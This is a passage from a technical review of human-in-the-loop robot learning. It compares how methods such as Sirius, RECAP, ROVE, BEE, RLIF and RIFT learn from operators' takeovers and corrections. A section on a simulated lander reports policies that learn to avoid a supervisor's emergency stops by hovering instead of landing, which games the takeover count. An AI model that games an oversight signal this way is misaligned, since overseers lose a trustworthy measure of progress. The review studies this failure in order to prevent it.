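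After a takeover, the method corrects the critic's values for up to ten of the preceding autonomous steps (one second of movement). Training pushes the value of each of these actions below that of the reference action by at least a small margin. Unlike PACT's penalty, this correction does not depend on how the critic scores the human's action. It also leaves the value of the reference action unchanged, so the critic can learn that pinching the rim was a bad choice without learning that every situation near a mug is bad. But the window is fixed at ten steps, so the correction would miss the bad grasp in the mug example, which came 20 steps before the takeover.

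Ranking actions isn't enough when no action can help. If a plug has fallen out of reach, for example, the critic may still give the situation a high value, and lowering one action relative to another doesn't change that. The operator can therefore mark a situation as unrecoverable. Its value becomes the return from never succeeding, which is negative because each step has a small cost. With $c$ as the cost per step and $h$ steps ahead, it is

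$$F_h = -c\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k.$$

One-step updates then spread this low value to the actions that led there. The mark adds evidence of failure that a log full of rescues lacks, but it covers only situations that nobody could save. If a skilled operator can catch a falling mug but the policy can't, the situation isn't marked unrecoverable, so its value can still be too high.

*ReF-HIL* succeeded in 92% to 100% of its unaided trials on five real-robot tasks, with 60 trials per task. Removing its changes to value learning lowered success on all five. The largest drop, from 95% to 47%, was on a task that involved routing two cables. The test removed the reference values, the ranking and the marks for unrecoverable situations together, so it doesn't show how much the treatment of takeovers contributed.

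HIL-SERL succeeded in only 0% to 17% of trials in the same comparison, although its creators had reported 100% on every task and it also reached 100% in Wang and Wang's tests after three to five hours. *ReF-HIL* needed only 18 to 63 minutes of active training to reach 90%, so a short training budget may explain part of HIL-SERL's poor result. The robots, tasks and operators also differed. A low score for HIL-SERL in one of these comparisons is therefore weak evidence that inflated values limited its performance.

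Luo, Wang and colleagues also compared their critic's estimates with the return from an episode that the robot completed alone, which is a better reference than PACT's. After five minutes of training, the estimates were off by 0.14 on average. Without the changes to value learning, they were off by 0.65, mostly because they were too low for the early steps. The comparison used a single episode, chosen because it went well, so it couldn't reveal inflated values before a failure. But it suggests that early in a long task, a critic may be more likely to undervalue good actions than to overvalue bad ones.

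## Sirius and π*0.6: deciding how much each part of the record should count

HIL-SERL's successors try to correct what the critic learns from a rescue. Another approach is to keep cloning the recorded actions but weight some more heavily than others. HG-DAgger is the extreme case, giving zero weight to everything the policy did. Intervention-weighted regression, Sirius and π\*0.6 also learn from the autonomous steps. All three treat human corrections as the best part of the record, which works only if the corrections are good.

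### Balancing rare takeovers against autonomous steps

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced intervention-weighted regression for tasks with bottlenecks, which are stages where only a precise sequence of actions works, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. The takeovers therefore show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them.

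Takeovers make up a small part of the log, so the method keeps human and autonomous steps in separate datasets and draws half of every training batch from each. If humans controlled 10% of the steps, each human step counts nine times as much as each autonomous step.

The autonomous steps stay in the training data because without them, Mandlekar and colleagues argue, the policy can change a great deal between rounds and start making different mistakes, for which nobody has recorded corrections. Copying some of its own past behaviour keeps the policy near situations in which a human has already shown it what to do.

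They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine. Operators watched a video stream in a web browser and steered the arm by moving a smartphone. Every policy started from 30 demonstrations, and the takeover methods then had three rounds of corrections.

| Autonomous success | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
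| More demonstrations, no takeovers | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps, no balancing | 74.7% | not tested |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Each method collected its own data, so a better policy could also have led to better data. To check, the researchers retrained on the data that HG-DAgger had collected. With balanced batches, success on these data was 87.3% for threading and 85.6% for the coffee machine, almost as high as in the last row. The improvement therefore came mainly from the weighting. (All the figures use each run's best checkpoint, which flatters every method a little.)

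The method still trains the policy to copy its own mistakes, because the steps just before a takeover count as much as any other autonomous step.

### Sirius: four kinds of data

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sirius, which is designed for robots that keep learning while they do real work. A human watches and steps in whenever necessary, so the human and robot together complete every job. Success therefore gives no information about the policy, as with the perfect rescuer in the mug example. Sirius instead uses the timing of the takeovers, on the assumption that the robot was doing something wrong shortly before each one.

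It sorts the recorded steps into four classes and decides how much of the training each class should make up:

- Takeover steps make up half.
- Pre-takeover steps, meaning the last 15 autonomous actions before a takeover, make up nothing.
- Demonstrations keep the share they have in the data.
- All other autonomous steps make up the rest.

If $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the data and $P^*(c)$ the intended share, each step in that class gets the weight $w(c) = P^*(c)/P(c)$. The policy then trains by weighted behavioural cloning on batches of $b$ steps:

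$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} w(c_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The scheme works only while demonstrations make up less than half of the data, since otherwise nothing is left for the autonomous steps.

#### A batch of 100 steps

Suppose a batch has the same proportions as the full dataset. The table shows how much one step of each class counts under three methods, with the weights scaled so that each column adds up to 100 over the whole batch.

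| Class | Steps in the batch | Sirius | Intervention-weighted regression | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.33 |
| Takeover | 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Pre-takeover | 10 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Other autonomous | 60 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |

Twelve of these steps show a mug tilting in the gripper. In six pre-takeover steps, the policy keeps lifting and the mug is about to slip. In two other autonomous steps, it also keeps lifting, but the tilt turns out to be harmless. In three takeover steps and one demonstration step, a human lowers the arm. A policy that fits the weighted data will lower the arm this often when it sees a tilting mug:

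| Method | Calculation | Chance of lowering the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 4 / 12 | 33% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 15.6 / 20 | 78% |
| Sirius | 16 / 17 | 94% |
| HG-DAgger | 13.3 / 13.3 | 100% |

HG-DAgger looks best here because nearly all the autonomous behaviour in this situation was bad. Sirius benefits from the 60 autonomous steps during the approach to the mug, where the policy usually does well.

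The result for Sirius depends on where the pre-takeover segment begins. Liu and colleagues chose 15 actions, or about two seconds, because that was their operator's average reaction time. In the hundred mug attempts, the human took over 20 steps after the bad grasp, so the grasp would fall outside the segment and count as normal autonomous behaviour. Among the 90 successful attempts, a third of the recorded grasps would still be rim grasps, as with plain cloning of every success. A longer segment would remove them, along with some good steps before the grasp.

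#### Sirius in practice

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, and on two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The policies started with 30 to 80 demonstrations. Each of the three rounds lasted until humans had contributed a third as many new steps as the original demonstrations contained.

Sirius had the highest autonomous success rate on all four tasks. It beat the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The 27% figure has weaker support because each real-robot result comes from one training run and 32 trials. A single operator also supplied all the takeovers for each task, so the length of the pre-takeover segment was measured on that operator and suited to them.

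Liu and colleagues trained two other methods on the data that Sirius had collected. Plain cloning did worse than Sirius, which they attribute to copied mistakes. Implicit Q-learning, which learns values from a fixed log, failed to learn useful values even with a reward of 1 for success, 0.25 for each human step and −0.25 for each pre-takeover step. One would expect this, since every episode in the log succeeds.

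Liu and colleagues also removed the special treatment of one class at a time, using data from the first round in simulation. Success fell in every case, so the gain did not come from the pre-takeover rule alone. Success was highest when takeovers made up half of the training. With a smaller share, the policy made too little use of the corrections. They suggest that a larger share made the data too uniform.

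#### Which episodes to keep

A robot that works every day accumulates a lot of data, most of it routine. The nut task alone produced more than 3,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 episodes and compared five rules for what to delete first: the oldest episodes, the newest, a random selection, those with the most takeovers, and those with the fewest.

Deleting the episodes with the fewest takeovers was the only rule that did at least as well as keeping everything. The rule kept 15% of the nut data and 30% of the tool data, and training reached a 90% success rate in half the time. It preserves the most human steps and probably the widest range of situations.

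It also makes the memory unrepresentative. In the example of the hundred mug attempts, it would first delete the 60 successes that the policy achieved alone and the 10 failures in which nobody intervened. The remaining attempts would be useful for cloning with Sirius's weights, but not for estimating how often the robot succeeds without help.

### π\*0.6: asking the model for good actions

Sirius gives every step in a class the same weight. The VLA π\*0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, instead learns from a separate judgement of each action. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call the training method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". After pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, it works as follows:

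1. The robot attempts a task many times. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when needed. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Failed attempts carry a large penalty.
3. For each action, the method checks whether the robot made more or less progress over the next 50 steps than the value function had predicted. The difference is called the advantage.
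4. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the new robot data counts as positive.
5. The model trains by cloning on all the data, good and bad, with this text as part of its input. When the robot works, the text is always "Advantage: positive".

With a reward of −1 per step, the advantage is

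$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V(o_t)$ is the value estimated from the robot's observation at step $t$. The text works like a controller label set to "human", except that it asks for good actions instead of human ones.

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) illustrates the purpose of a value function with an espresso machine. A robot that picks up the coffee-filled portafilter at the wrong angle will struggle to insert it later. A good value function drops at the grasp, where the mistake happened, rather than at the insertion.

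RECAP always labels human corrections positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues write that this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. But they also write that even experts "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions", and that taking over disrupts the task.

#### Scoring a rescued attempt

The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far, including demonstrations, autonomous attempts, and attempts with takeovers. Each attempt has a single success-or-failure label, and the paper gives no separate rule for attempts that a human rescued. If a rescued attempt counts as a success in RECAP, that label also covers the policy's mistakes before the rescue. HABC, by contrast, does not apply the outcome to anything before the last takeover.

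Amin and colleagues describe the value function as an estimate for the mixture of humans and earlier policies that produced the data. It therefore predicts how long the task will take when a human may help. Its input does not indicate who is in control.

The penalty for time offers some protection. Suppose the value function predicts 500 remaining steps just before a robot grasps a mug. If the action has no effect on the outcome, the prediction should fall to 450 after 50 more steps. The table shows the advantage of the grasp in four invented cases.

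| What happens | Predicted steps left, 50 steps later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Good grasp | 440 | +10 |
| Bad grasp, slow rescue | 600 | −150 |
| Bad grasp, quick rescue | 400 | +50 |
| Bad grasp, no rescue | 2,000, including the penalty for failure | −1,550 |

With a threshold of zero, a bad grasp followed by a slow rescue still gets the correct negative label, because the rescue takes extra time. The value of −150 is far too mild, but the label depends only on which side of the threshold the action is on. If the operator finishes the job faster than the policy usually does, however, the bad grasp gets a positive label, and the model learns to grasp the mug badly when asked for a good action.

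This is a prediction, and Amin and colleagues do not report how often rescued mistakes receive positive labels. The problem should be greatest early in training, when the policy is much slower than the operator. At 50 actions a second, 50 steps last only one second, so the value function has to detect the trouble almost immediately for the label to be right.

#### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, using two robot arms with simple grippers. They measured success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). Adding data from the robot's own practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which was tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso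 drinks for 13 hours in a row.

Box assembly is the clearest example of training on mixed control. Each of its two rounds added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second.

Corrections can't explain all of the improvement. The researchers used none for T-shirts and shorts, because the policy was becoming about as fast as the operators and was hard to correct, yet throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds. In another test, the policy learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of attempts. The main text describes this as learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much humans helped.

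Amin and colleagues also compared labels with weights on the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression uses the same value function to give better actions more weight, much as Sirius does with its classes. Trained on the same data, it produced a reasonably successful policy, but a much slower one than RECAP's. They point out that weighting largely discards the poor actions, while RECAP can learn from them as examples of what "negative" means. None of their experiments tested the automatic positive label for corrections or the scoring of rescued attempts.

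An independent team had less success with RECAP. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted it for a humanoid robot that moves bags of crisps from a box to a supermarket shelf. They also labelled all corrections positive. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% after the first round and fell to 22% after the second, with 50 trials each time. The rise could easily be chance, but the fall is less likely to be. Sala Sisó and colleagues think the robot's own attempts had come to dominate the data, and 75 of the 116 autonomous attempts failed.

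The refined robot also stopped after placing one bag, although the original policy had placed four in a row. The value function gave its highest score to a finished placement, so turning back for the next bag lowered the score and got a negative label. The labels were consistent with the stated goal, but that goal didn't include continuing to the next bag.

### Are corrections good actions?

There are good reasons to trust corrections. As Mandlekar and colleagues observed, a correction usually begins where the policy is stuck and ends when the robot is past the difficulty, so it may be the only example of success from that situation. Even a clumsy correction that saves the mug is better than an action that drops it. The value function also has little data about such situations, so letting it overrule the operator could discard the few useful examples.

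However, these reasons apply to the correction as a whole, while the policy copies it step by step. An operator who takes over, hesitates for a second and then lowers the mug has made a good correction that starts with a second of bad examples. Weighting increases the influence of those examples. If two of the ten takeover steps in the batch of 100 show hesitation, they make up 2% of the log but get 10% of the training weight under both Sirius and intervention-weighted regression. If takeovers became rarer and made up only 2% of the data, every takeover step would count 25 times. RECAP would label the hesitation positive, and the policy is always conditioned on the positive label when it controls the robot.

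#### Hesitant corrections on humanoids

*ROVE* (2026), from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division and three universities, examines this problem on a humanoid robot with many-jointed hands. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot by moving their own body. To take over, they must match the robot's posture as closely as possible, often when it is about to fail. They can't feel what the robot touches, and its joints don't move exactly like a person's. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to adjust.

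*ROVE* therefore divides each rescued attempt into the policy's part, an adaptation stage, and a recovery stage that starts when the human begins to make steady progress. It applies a penalty of 500, the same as for an unaided failure, at the end of the adaptation stage. Mistakes before the takeover then score about as badly as if nobody had helped, which closes the gap in RECAP.

The critic is deliberately optimistic, giving more weight to outcomes better than its current estimate than to worse ones. If two recoveries from the same situation took 100 and 300 steps, an ordinary critic would predict the average, 200. If better outcomes counted nine times as much, the estimate would be 120, closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Without the penalty, this optimism would also inflate the value of mistakes that a human usually rescues. The critic then labels the top 30% of all actions positive,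 applying the same cutoff to corrections.

Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials per policy). HG-DAgger, which copied the corrections as they were, did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. HG-DAgger's policy reproduced the flaw in the data, which is good evidence that imperfect corrections can do harm.

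The placement of the penalty may matter too. If the penalty comes at the start of the takeover, the operator's adjustments count as part of a successful recovery. In a version with a longer lookahead, success on the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% when the penalty was placed there. With 20 trials each, that is a difference of only three successes, so it could be chance.

*ROVE* also did better on average than a version of RECAP, but that version labelled only the recovery stage positive and used *ROVE*'s penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how the original RECAP would cope with hesitant operators. Hesitation may be less of a problem for the original, because its robots are pairs of arms with simple grippers. The *ROVE* team notes that people can often correct such arms smoothly with a 3D mouse or a matching pair of arms.

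#### Corrections that are reliable in some directions

Even smooth corrections can be more consistent in some movements than in others. Someone plugging in a charger, for example, has to line it up precisely but can hold the wrist in several ways. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured human corrections on a seven-joint robot arm and found that their spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one.

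BEE leaves a VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model learns from the takeovers what a human would do in place of each proposal, and how much the corrections vary in each direction. The small policy then maximises its estimated reward while staying close to the predicted human action $\hat a^H$. The distance between the two is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(a_j - \hat a^H_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

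where $D$ is the number of action dimensions and $\sigma_j$ is the predicted spread in dimension $j$. If one joint has a spread of 0.1 and another of 0.3, moving 0.3 away from the human's action adds nine times as much to the distance for the first joint as for the second. The policy therefore follows the human closely where corrections agree and has more freedom where they differ.

BEE's main comparison was with RLT, which also adjusts a fixed VLA and learns from takeovers. After a takeover, BEE stores both the VLA's proposal and the human's action, while RLT overwrites the proposal with the human's action. During training, RLT's policy therefore sometimes receives the human's action as input, which never happens when the robot works alone.

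| Autonomous success | VLA alone | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Each result comes from 60 trials, and every method had the same amount of robot time. RLT does learn the charger task when given about three times as much online data, reaching 96.7% success. Zhao and colleagues also used DAgger to train the VLA directly on the operator's corrections for this task. Success fell from 90% to 63%, so copying the corrections made a good policy worse on robot arms, as it had on a humanoid.

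In further tests on the snack task, BEE's performance depended on how it used the corrections. It did much worse when the policy copied the raw corrections, and also when the constraint treated all directions alike. It did worst when the correction model did not receive the VLA's proposal. Guo and colleagues' residual head, by contrast, worked only when it could *not* see the full proposal. That head controlled the robot directly, and seeing the proposal let it ignore the large model's knowledge. BEE's correction model only predicts what the human would do, so ignoring differences between proposals is useful there. A separate penalty keeps the robot's actions close to the VLA's proposal.

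BEE measures whether corrections agree with each other, not whether they are good. If an operator always pushes the charger slightly too far to the left, the corrections are very consistent, and BEE will constrain the policy to them most tightly. A wide spread may only mean that several movements work equally well. *ROVE*'s critic can in principle detect a consistent mistake because it evaluates actions by what follows them, but it needs enough attempts in which somebody did something better.

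## A simulated lander that avoids takeovers without landing

An operator's correction can be clumsy even when stepping in was the right decision. Some methods therefore also learn from the decision to step in, and from the long stretches in which the operator watched and could have taken over but didn't. These methods use the autonomous part of the log, which HG-DAgger discards, but they depend on an assumption about why people step in.

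### Counting no takeover as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, assume that a supervisor has a standard of "good enough". While the robot meets it, the supervisor leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. When the robot falls below it, they take over and bring it back. The method, EIL, learns a cost for each action in each situation, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The log puts three conditions on these costs:

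- Autonomous actions well before a takeover were good enough, so they should cost at most 0.
- The last 15 autonomous actions before a takeover were bad, so they should cost more than 0.
- Each human action should cost less than any alternative in the same situation.

A violation adds to the training loss in proportion to its size. EIL only has to learn which side of the threshold an action is on, not exactly how good the action is.

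A human supervisor tested this with a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp right turn. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training. The human's steering scored 0.0114 for jerkiness.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
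| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

HG-DAgger's car stopped colliding sooner, but it weaved because its training data consisted largely of abrupt rescues. The autonomous steps made EIL's steering 38% less jerky. In simulation, EIL also learned faster than HG-DAgger.

EIL depends on the supervisor having a sensible and stable standard. A simulated supervisor that was too strict did more of the driving and kept the car from reaching varied situations. One that was too lax gave the car too little to learn from. In a racing game, the supervisor was a neural network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

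### A penalty for each takeover

EIL still copies the human's actions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid such situations.

RLIF gives the last autonomous step before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0, so there is no reward for completing the task. It then trains an ordinary reinforcement learning method on the whole log.

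This works well for the hundred mug attempts. Without discounting, the average penalty is 0 for a handle grasp and −0.75 for a rim grasp, because 30 of the 40 rim grasps ended in a takeover. That gap is three times as large as the one a critic learns from the outcomes. With a perfect rescuer, the outcomes no longer distinguish the two grasps, but the gap in penalties grows to 1. However, a robot that never touches the mug also has a penalty of 0.

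Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors of different skill. One function judged the actions, and a separate, often much worse policy made the corrections. The supervisor took over with 95% probability when its action scored clearly better than the robot's, and with 5% probability otherwise. In the table, Walker and Hopper scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100, and Pen scores are success rates.

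| Task and supervisor's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen (turning a pen in a robot hand), 90% | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Pen, 10% | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walker (two-legged walking), 110% | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walker, 20% | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopper, 15% | 25 | 108 | 75 |

RLIF tolerates poor corrections much better than poor judgement about when to take over. The 20% supervisor's result on Walker is remarkable, but only its corrections were those of a novice, and its judgement was an expert's. The score fell from 103 to 67 when the judge was trained on data from a 60% expert, and to 34 when it was trained on data from a 10% expert.

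RLIF also had sources of information other than the penalties. With a near-perfect supervisor, it scored 107 on Walker even when the takeovers came at random and so carried no information about mistakes. In that case it probably learned from the supervisor's actions and from the ten expert demonstrations in its memory at the start.

With a real operator and a robot arm, RLIF inserted a peg in all 20 test trials after about 20 minutes of training, and unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. These runs also began with a few demonstrations, though imperfect ones.

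Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \min(\text{shortfall of the judge},\ \text{shortfall of the supervisor}) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much worse than the supervisor's choice an action can be before the supervisor steps in, and $\epsilon$ reflects how often the learned policy differs from the supervisor or the judge. The proof requires that neither the supervisor nor the judge would trigger a takeover. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, the last term is $100\,\delta\epsilon$, so the bound is weak when the supervisor is tolerant. Another proof shows that every policy that is optimal under a strict supervisor is also optimal under a more tolerant one, though other policies may then be optimal too.

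### Staying away from the ground

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows what can go wrong with a tolerant supervisor. It uses Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which a craft fires its engines to land on a pad. The supervisor can intervene only by pressing an emergency stop that ends the run, and does so only when the craft descends too fast near the ground.

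Policies trained with RLIF's penalty learned to avoid the stop by staying away from the ground, though how they did this varied between training runs. Anyone who measured progress by counting takeovers would conclude that training had worked.

The penalty did not favor landing over hovering. Suppose a soft landing is worth 200 points, hovering is worth 0, and a fast descent always triggers a stop. A policy that always lands softly has zero stops, and so do a policy that always hovers and one that lands softly in 30% of runs and hovers in the rest. All three have the same takeover record, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

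#### The geometry

For any policy, let $d(s,a)$ be the share of its time that it spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less. If the supervisor steps in with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the policy's takeover rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The possible values of $d$ form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Because the takeover rate is a weighted sum, minimising it is like finding the solid's lowest point. There can be one such point, as when a cube balances on a corner, or infinitely many, as when it rests on a face.

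The supervisor's rule determines how the cube rests. If the supervisor steps in whenever the robot departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids every takeover. If the supervisor objects to a single action in a single situation, almost any policy will do. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by

$$\max_{d,\,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \ \sum_{s,a} \big(d(s,a) - d'(s,a)\big)\, r^*(s,a),$$

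where $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$ contains the policies with the fewest takeovers and $r^*$ is the true reward, which the learner never receives. This is the largest difference in real performance between two policies that are equally good at avoiding takeovers. The smaller it is, the more informative the supervisor. In the example with hovering and landing, it is 200 points. If the supervisor also stopped any craft that hovered for too long, it would shrink to almost nothing.

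RLIF's learning algorithm includes a small bonus for varied actions, which in theory breaks the tie between policies in favour of the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers. This may favour flying around over landing, because landing requires precise control.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

The proposed remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), breaks the tie with an earlier policy that already knows something about the task, for instance one cloned from demonstrations. RIFT maximises

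$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the earlier policy $\pi_0$. The weight $\omega$ was 0.001 for the lander, so avoiding a stop mattered far more than staying close.

If $\omega$ is very small and a policy with no takeovers exists, RIFT chooses among such policies as if the reward for an action were the logarithm of its probability under the earlier policy. Suppose that at some height the earlier policy descends slowly 50% of the time and climbs 5% of the time. The reward is then ln 0.5 = −0.69 for descending and ln 0.05 = −3.00 for climbing, which favors descending.

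RIFT penalizes a policy for its distance from the earlier policy. The earlier policy itself has no such penalty, so a different policy can score higher only if it causes fewer takeovers. In theory, RIFT therefore never increases the takeover rate and lowers it whenever possible, but this guarantee does not cover landings.

RIFT learned to land under the supervisor who stopped only fast descents. Its policies also landed when the supervisor stopped descents at the expert's normal speed as well. These policies came down more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

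#### Late, missed and false stops

Real supervisors react late, so Pronovost and colleagues delayed every stop by a fixed number of steps. For this test, they used a stricter supervisor that stopped any action a trained value function rated clearly below the best one. The table shows how often the policies landed without a supervisor.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
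| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied by up to 27 percentage points either way, so the differences in its results at short delays mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. A late stop puts the −1 penalty on an action that may be unrelated to the mistake. RIFT receives equally misplaced penalties, but the earlier policy still pulls it towards landing.

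Missed stops harmed RIFT less than false alarms did. When the supervisor overlooked 99% of the actions it should have stopped, RIFT landed 95% of the time and RLIF 20%. A false alarm does more harm to RIFT because it ends the run and hides everything that would have followed. When 99% of otherwise successful runs contained a false alarm, RIFT landed 61% of the time and RLIF 59%. RIFT's lead at this rate was only two percentage points, although Pronovost and colleagues describe a significant advantage for it even at very high rates of false alarms.

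Marking a stop as the end of the task can also teach the policy to avoid stops, because the critic then counts no future reward after the stop. In one test with the penalty set to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops marked this way, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore keeps the estimated value of the next situation in the critic's target, even though the run has ended.

#### When the earlier policy doesn't help

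RIFT depends on the information in the earlier policy. If that policy acts at random, RIFT reduces to RLIF. One earlier policy, trained only on the takeover penalty, landed in nearly half of its runs, but RIFT hardly improved it because that policy added no information beyond what the stops already provided.

RIFT can also fail when the earlier policy is useful. When the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal motion, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground, which the supervisor's stops did nothing to prevent. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for breaking ties is always right. If two or more policies are tied, then whichever one is chosen, another would have been better under some possible true reward.

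These runs lasted 2.5 million steps with no human supervision. A person operating a real robot can watch only a tiny fraction of that many steps.

### Why a person steps in

The lander's supervisors follow known rules. For a human supervisor, the learner has to guess the rule from the log. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision directly. Their example is a household robot whose arm moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. They also have to decide before the robot acts, so the decision depends on what they *expect* it to do. The model gives the probability of a takeover as

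$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\big),$$

where $a_h$ is the action the person would take, $\hat\pi$ is their mental model of the robot, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the person's action would be better than the robot's expected action by 3 for the glass jar and 0.5 for the plastic one.

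| Effort of stepping in | Takeover, glass jar | Takeover, plastic jar |
|---|---|---|
| Low ($c = 1$) | 98% | 31% |
| High ($c = 3$) | 50% | 0.6% |

If a person can easily take over but doesn't, that is good evidence that the robot was about to do something sensible. There is almost no such evidence when the controls are awkward and the jar is plastic, but EIL would label the action "good enough" in every case.

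MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's mental model of the robot, to reproduce when the person took over and what the person did. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities under the policy. MILE therefore needs no reward or separate value function.

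In four simulated tasks, MILE had or tied for the best success rate after 15 or fewer episodes with takeovers. But the simulated human followed MILE's own model of when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage over the other methods. A test with a real operator is more convincing. In it, a robot arm learned to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole and reached 80% success after 12 episodes, while the other methods made little progress. In a study with ten participants, MILE also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained to classify them.

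Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current situation. A person may instead watch and wait for the robot to fail in a way that is easy to fix.

#### Stalled progress

The takeover study by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggests that people do react to more than the current moment. The researchers scored about 200,000 steps from simulated robot arms with value functions from separately trained expert policies. Relative to the best action available, the robot's action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. But progress, measured as the change in value over the preceding steps, did differ, and people usually stepped in after it had stalled or reversed.

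They turned this into a simple rule that a takeover becomes likely when the change in value is below a threshold. The best fit used the last nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the value had to fall and not merely stop rising. The table compares this rule with two others on data not used to fit it.

| Rule for predicting takeovers | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers it predicted |
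|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled or reversed | 18% | 61% |

Progress predicted takeovers better than single actions did, but more than four out of five predictions based on progress were still wrong. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If they were told to do this, it would partly explain why progress was the better predictor.

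The choice of takeover rule changes which learning method looks best. HG-DAgger did well with simulated supervisors who react to single poor actions, while HIL-SERL improved when takeovers came at random. Four real participants then supervised six methods on two tasks. The progress rule ranked the six methods in exactly the same order as the participants' results, a match that a random order would produce with probability 1 in 720. RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn from the participants within 8,000 to 12,000 steps, though both might have succeeded with more time.

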